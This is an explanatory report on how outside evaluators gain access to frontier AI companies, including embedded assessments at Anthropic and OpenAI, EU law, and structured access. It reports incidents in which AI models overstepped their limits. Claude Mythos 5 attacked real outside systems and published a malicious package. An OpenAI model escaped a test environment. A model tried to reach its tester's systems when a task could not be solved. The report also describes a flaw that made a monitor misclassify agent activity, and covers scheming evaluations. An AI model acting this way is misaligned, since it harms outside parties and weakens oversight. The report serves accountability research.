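Anthropic reported four serious incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of files, so the company found the fourth only later, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

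Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

The incidents involved seven runs. If each run corresponds to one transcript, an auditor reading transcripts at random would have had to read a share f of the collection to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, where

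(1 − f)⁷ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%

That is about 167 million transcripts. A targeted search is far more efficient, but auditors need to know what to search for and have all the files. If METR had received only the transcripts that Anthropic already knew about, it would have missed the same transcripts as the first search.

Outside testers found a similar problem with far fewer runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute found unsanctioned actions against real people during its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), they occurred in nine of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. At that rate, ten runs would give a 90% chance of seeing the problem at least once (1 − (34/43)¹⁰). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and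 the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases, so an ordinary customer might not have seen the same behaviour.

The test situation mattered more here than access to the weights. Anthropic had full access to its models, yet its checks before release did not reveal the potential for misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems, but has since added one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also runs automated monitors over transcripts of its internal evaluations, and these monitors found further configuration mistakes that models had used without compromising outside systems.

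Testers may also need records from outside the conversation. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an external service to try to reach the institute's systems, which triggered a security alert. The institute also uses a monitor to look for cheating, but treats the results as minimum figures because the monitor may miss some cases.

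### Working out why Claude Mythos 5 did it

In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet around it as simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, after further experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that its behaviour was reckless.

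| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | The model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of its actions | Transcripts, including reasoning |
| Showing fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems | Transcripts and queries |
| Interrupting the model to ask about harm | It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was private | Ability to resume a transcript |
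| Adding signs of reality and rerunning the model | At one point it became far more likely to say that the target might be real (88%, up from 11%), but it went ahead about as often as before | Ability to edit and resume a transcript |
| Reading activations | Weak signs that the model was less certain than it claimed | Weights |

Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind came from the transcript and from rerunning the model. Activations added a little support. Anthropic trusts the model's reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But unlike the reruns, both depend on the model reporting honestly, which was in doubt here.

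An outside team could do similar work on the UK AISI incident because the institute had run the tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated versions of the test, the model's reasoning and direct questions. The model often attacked in situations where it said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies and recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

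That advice also applies to Anthropic's attempts to test whether its newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about assuming that they would behave the same way on the real internet.

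## What access should outside evaluators of frontier models have?

Anthropic could revise its explanation of Claude Mythos 5's behaviour because its researchers had the full transcripts and could rerun the model and read its activations. Outside evaluators have only what a company agrees or is legally required to share.

### From queries to a desk in the office

Until 2026, companies mostly let outsiders query a model shortly before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government safety institutes, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, examining its biological, cyber and software abilities and the strength of its safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

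Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late and cover too little. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. For example, a test of the finished product could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

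The non-profit METR carried out the first assessment from inside a company in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found, in which changing a single setting on the computer made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A copy of the model's weights would not have helped, because the flaw was not in the model.

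The non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could question staff and ask for more transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise soon afterwards.

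### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic announced its arrangement in October and OpenAI in November. The table compares three of the resulting assessments.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, about as much as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
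| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| What the company can remove from the report | Information in set categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic gave the METR team laptops and office space, and encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto a report. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged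 material and model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that limited the METR reviewers to one internal document and let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

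Anthropic redacted much more from a report based on far deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this report, it had the right to redact any non-public information, which was broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

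METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

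ProPublica's COMPAS data contained a mistake for three years, and Barenstein could find it because the data were public. Only people with access to the redacted evidence could find a similar mistake in METR's report. Still, METR's access gave readers an assessment they could not have got from Anthropic alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But after seeing private data, METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

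OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It can choose its own searches and experiments within the agreed limits. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work. The comparison seems fair, although Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

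Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

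Transluce, one of the assessors, shares part of the criticism. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more material, but Transluce will publish a list of those requests and OpenAI's answers. Transluce can report only on released models, although the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on risks that arise before release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

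Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects readers from rumours, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But it also gives OpenAI considerable influence over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

Companies can also ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay, like the 30 days pymetrics had in its hiring audit, is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company broke a promise.

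### What governments can demand

The British and American institutes get access only if companies agree to provide it. That access can be broader than what ordinary customers get, as when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators, chosen by the company, test models that pose systemic risks. Companies may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have looked for a suitable evaluator and found none.

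The AI Act itself binds companies whether or not they sign. Article 91 allows the European Commission to demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse.

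The Commission sets the scope, and the company cannot redact what the Commission's experts see. The article does not name weights, training data or staff interviews. "Further technical means" could cover weights, but a company might dispute that. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the public could learn even less from its evaluation than from METR's redacted report.

Charnock and colleagues summarise narrower rules in two American states. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the state's rules on safety frameworks. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Illinois audit could resemble the pymetrics audit, because much of it would check whether the company did what it had said it would do.

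### Access without handing over the weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them, copy them and remove the safeguards. In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as an alternative to both publishing a model and keeping it entirely private. Under this approach, people use the model through a channel the developer controls, so the developer can set conditions, watch for misuse and withdraw access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) gives OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a programme for academic researchers, as an early example.

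Interfaces built for customers usually return only text. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), they lack the depth and flexibility that much outside research requires. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager argued in 2023 for separate research interfaces that would reveal more of a model's workings without releasing its weights.

*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a working system of this kind for models whose weights are already public.

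1. A researcher writes a short program stating which internal numbers to read or change while the model processes a text.
2. The software turns these instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to a server that holds the weights.
3. The server runs the model with the requested changes and returns the results.

An evaluator could use a similar interface to repeat many of the activation experiments on Claude or GPT models without receiving a copy of the weights. The system doesn't show that a company could keep its weights secret this way, because its designers had no secret weights to protect. Every internal number that a server returns reveals a little about the model, so the owner would have to restrict and monitor requests. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats the effect of deeper access on the risk of theft as an unanswered question.

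Other proposals start from how confident the auditor needs to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) borrows a similar distinction from accounting. Below a minimum level of access, an auditor can offer only "limited" rather than "reasonable" assurance. For example, an auditor who sees a company's policies but no records of their use can judge what the company intended but not whether the policies work.

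These grades would make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a thorough one. But a single grade for a whole company could mislead, because deep access to a model doesn't support conclusions about the company's incident records. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims and trying to verify or refute each one. Giving each claim its own grade would be more informative than grading the company as a whole.

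### Which materials answer which safety question?

The audits of scoring systems offer a better guide to some questions about frontier models than to others.

| Safety question | Materials that matter most | Closest case among scoring systems | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model harm people in ordinary use? | Usage and incident records | Swedish welfare investigations | Close |
| Could it do something dangerous? | Queries with safeguards off, plus time and computing power | Test applications for hiring filters | Partly |
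| Does it have a concealed aim? | Training records, full reasoning and reruns, possibly weights | Volkswagen's test-detecting software | Not very |
| Has the company kept a promise? | Documents, code, logs and staff | The pymetrics audit | Close |

Suppose one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, and a chatbot handles 200 million conversations a day. About 200 people a day would be affected, but an evaluator who sent 10,000 typical queries would almost certainly see no such cases. The company's records would already contain them. Access to the model's weights would add little, as with COMPAS or the Swedish benefit checks.

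The Swedish case also suggests that evaluators should ask for a random sample of all conversations, because those flagged by a company's automated filter do not show how much harm the filter misses. A random sample would probably miss a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations, so evaluators also need complaints, incident reports and the ability to search conversations. The comparison with welfare checks is limited here, because a transcript can show that a chatbot gave bad medical advice but not whether anyone followed it.

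To learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator has to query a version with its safeguards off. Otherwise the model might refuse, and the evaluator could miss an ability that someone could still use by stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards. The evaluator then has to test the safeguards separately, with all of them switched on. Charnock and colleagues note that companies have already given some evaluators versions that do not refuse.

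If a model completes a task even once, it has the ability, but if it fails, the evaluator may just not have tried hard enough. A model that succeeds at a difficult task in 2% of attempts has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰) and a 95% chance in 150. If each attempt takes hours of computing, an evaluator with unlimited permission but a small budget could easily miss the ability. Auditors who send test applications to a hiring filter also need many trials, but the filter only produces scores and has no hidden abilities to draw out. Evaluators of a language model may also need to train it on a few correct answers, in case it is performing below its ability.

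A concealed aim is the hardest of these to investigate. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) divides the problem into four claims that a developer should be able to support.

| Claim | Materials for checking it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, the rules for rewarding answers, and versions saved during training |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | The model, its full reasoning, and control over its inputs |
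| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | Complete records of that use |
| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | Full reasoning and the monitors themselves |

The right-hand column is an inference from the claims, but it overlaps heavily with what OpenAI has agreed to provide. For the first stage, Apollo will receive selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and the behaviours that monitors flagged. Flagged behaviours would not be enough for the third claim, because they exclude anything the monitors missed. Anthropic's first search for serious incidents also missed a whole set of files, though for a more ordinary reason.

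None of the four claims obviously requires a copy of the weights. Neither the hidden-objective experiment nor *AuditBench* showed that auditors need the weights to find a planted fault. The case for access to a model's internals could become much stronger if models increasingly reason without writing anything down. For now, it makes more sense for evaluators to ask first for training records, full reasoning and the ability to rerun a model from any point, and for developers to provide the internals through a controlled interface.

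Scoring systems are a poor guide to what access evaluators of frontier models should have. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised an emissions test, so investigators could find it by searching the code for the test curves. A language model's concealed aim would emerge from training, and evaluators have no equivalent to search for. The health-care score is a closer parallel, because its designers unintentionally put Black patients at a disadvantage by training it on the wrong label. Rewards in training may likewise give a language model an aim that nobody chose, so evaluators have good reason to examine those rewards.

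Checking a promise resembles the older audits much more. Suppose a company promises to monitor its internal AI agents. The share of harmful actions it catches is

share caught = coverage × detection rate × share of flags that staff handle properly

Suppose a company's monitoring covers 90% of harmful actions, the monitor flags 80% of those, and staff respond correctly to 90% of the flagged actions. The company then catches about 65% of harmful actions. An evaluator with a copy of the monitor and some test transcripts could measure only the 80%. Coverage depends on the company's live systems, where METR found the misclassified activity, and the response rate depends on its staff. Similarly, auditors had to examine pymetrics's review procedure to learn how easily a failing model might get through.

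The hiring audit also shows the risk of limiting an audit's scope, since pymetrics and its auditors agreed to leave out combinations of sex and race. If a company selects which of its promises an evaluator may examine, the evaluator could truthfully report that the company kept them all and still miss problems outside that selection. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get whatever they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing.

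### The costs, and how far safeguards reduce them

Theft of the weights would be the most serious risk, because it could give an attacker a powerful model with no safeguards. Each additional person or account with access gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other, attackers probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

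Charnock and colleagues reply that embedded work can be safer than remote work, because evaluators use the company's computers in its offices and the company does not have to send credentials over the internet. The European Central Bank's bank inspectors work similarly, with read-only access from a room they can lock. Few of the questions above require taking weights out of the building, so the risk of theft is a strong argument against copying them but a weak one against access in general.

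Usage records raise a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. A company could run an evaluator's code and return only totals, as Amsterdam did with its welfare records. Totals work well for harms that the evaluator can define in advance, but somebody has to read conversations to notice unexpected ones. Evaluators could limit the intrusion by reading a small sample with names removed, under rules like those research centres use for health records, where staff check all material before it leaves. Transcripts of a company's own agents raise fewer privacy concerns, because most do not involve a member of the public.

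Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators can remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues suggest barring evaluators from working for a competitor for a set period. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule might be less of a risk than an employee who can move to a rival at once.

Redaction also protects secrets, but the public must then trust the evaluator instead of seeing the evidence. METR has the right to state when a redaction affects its conclusions, which helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust. A second evaluator or a regulator with access to the full report could check the work. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors does not obviously apply to a government body that has to keep secrets.

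Companies also worry about lawsuits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a plaintiff might seek an AI evaluator's report in the same way. Workday avoided disclosing its bias tests by having lawyers direct them, but that approach would undermine an evaluation meant for publication. As long as evaluation is voluntary, a company that invites it takes on a legal risk that less open competitors avoid. Requiring evaluations from every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

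Security measures do least to answer the objection that an evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them.

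METR has some protection against financial pressure. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in six months. Transluce is also working at OpenAI without payment. An evaluator may still soften a report to keep its access, since losing access would end the work that donors are paying for. Using several evaluators and publishing every refused request would help.

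Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can end the arrangement. Illinois's annual audit does not fully solve this problem, since the developer still picks and hires the auditor. The European Commission can appoint experts whom the company did not choose.
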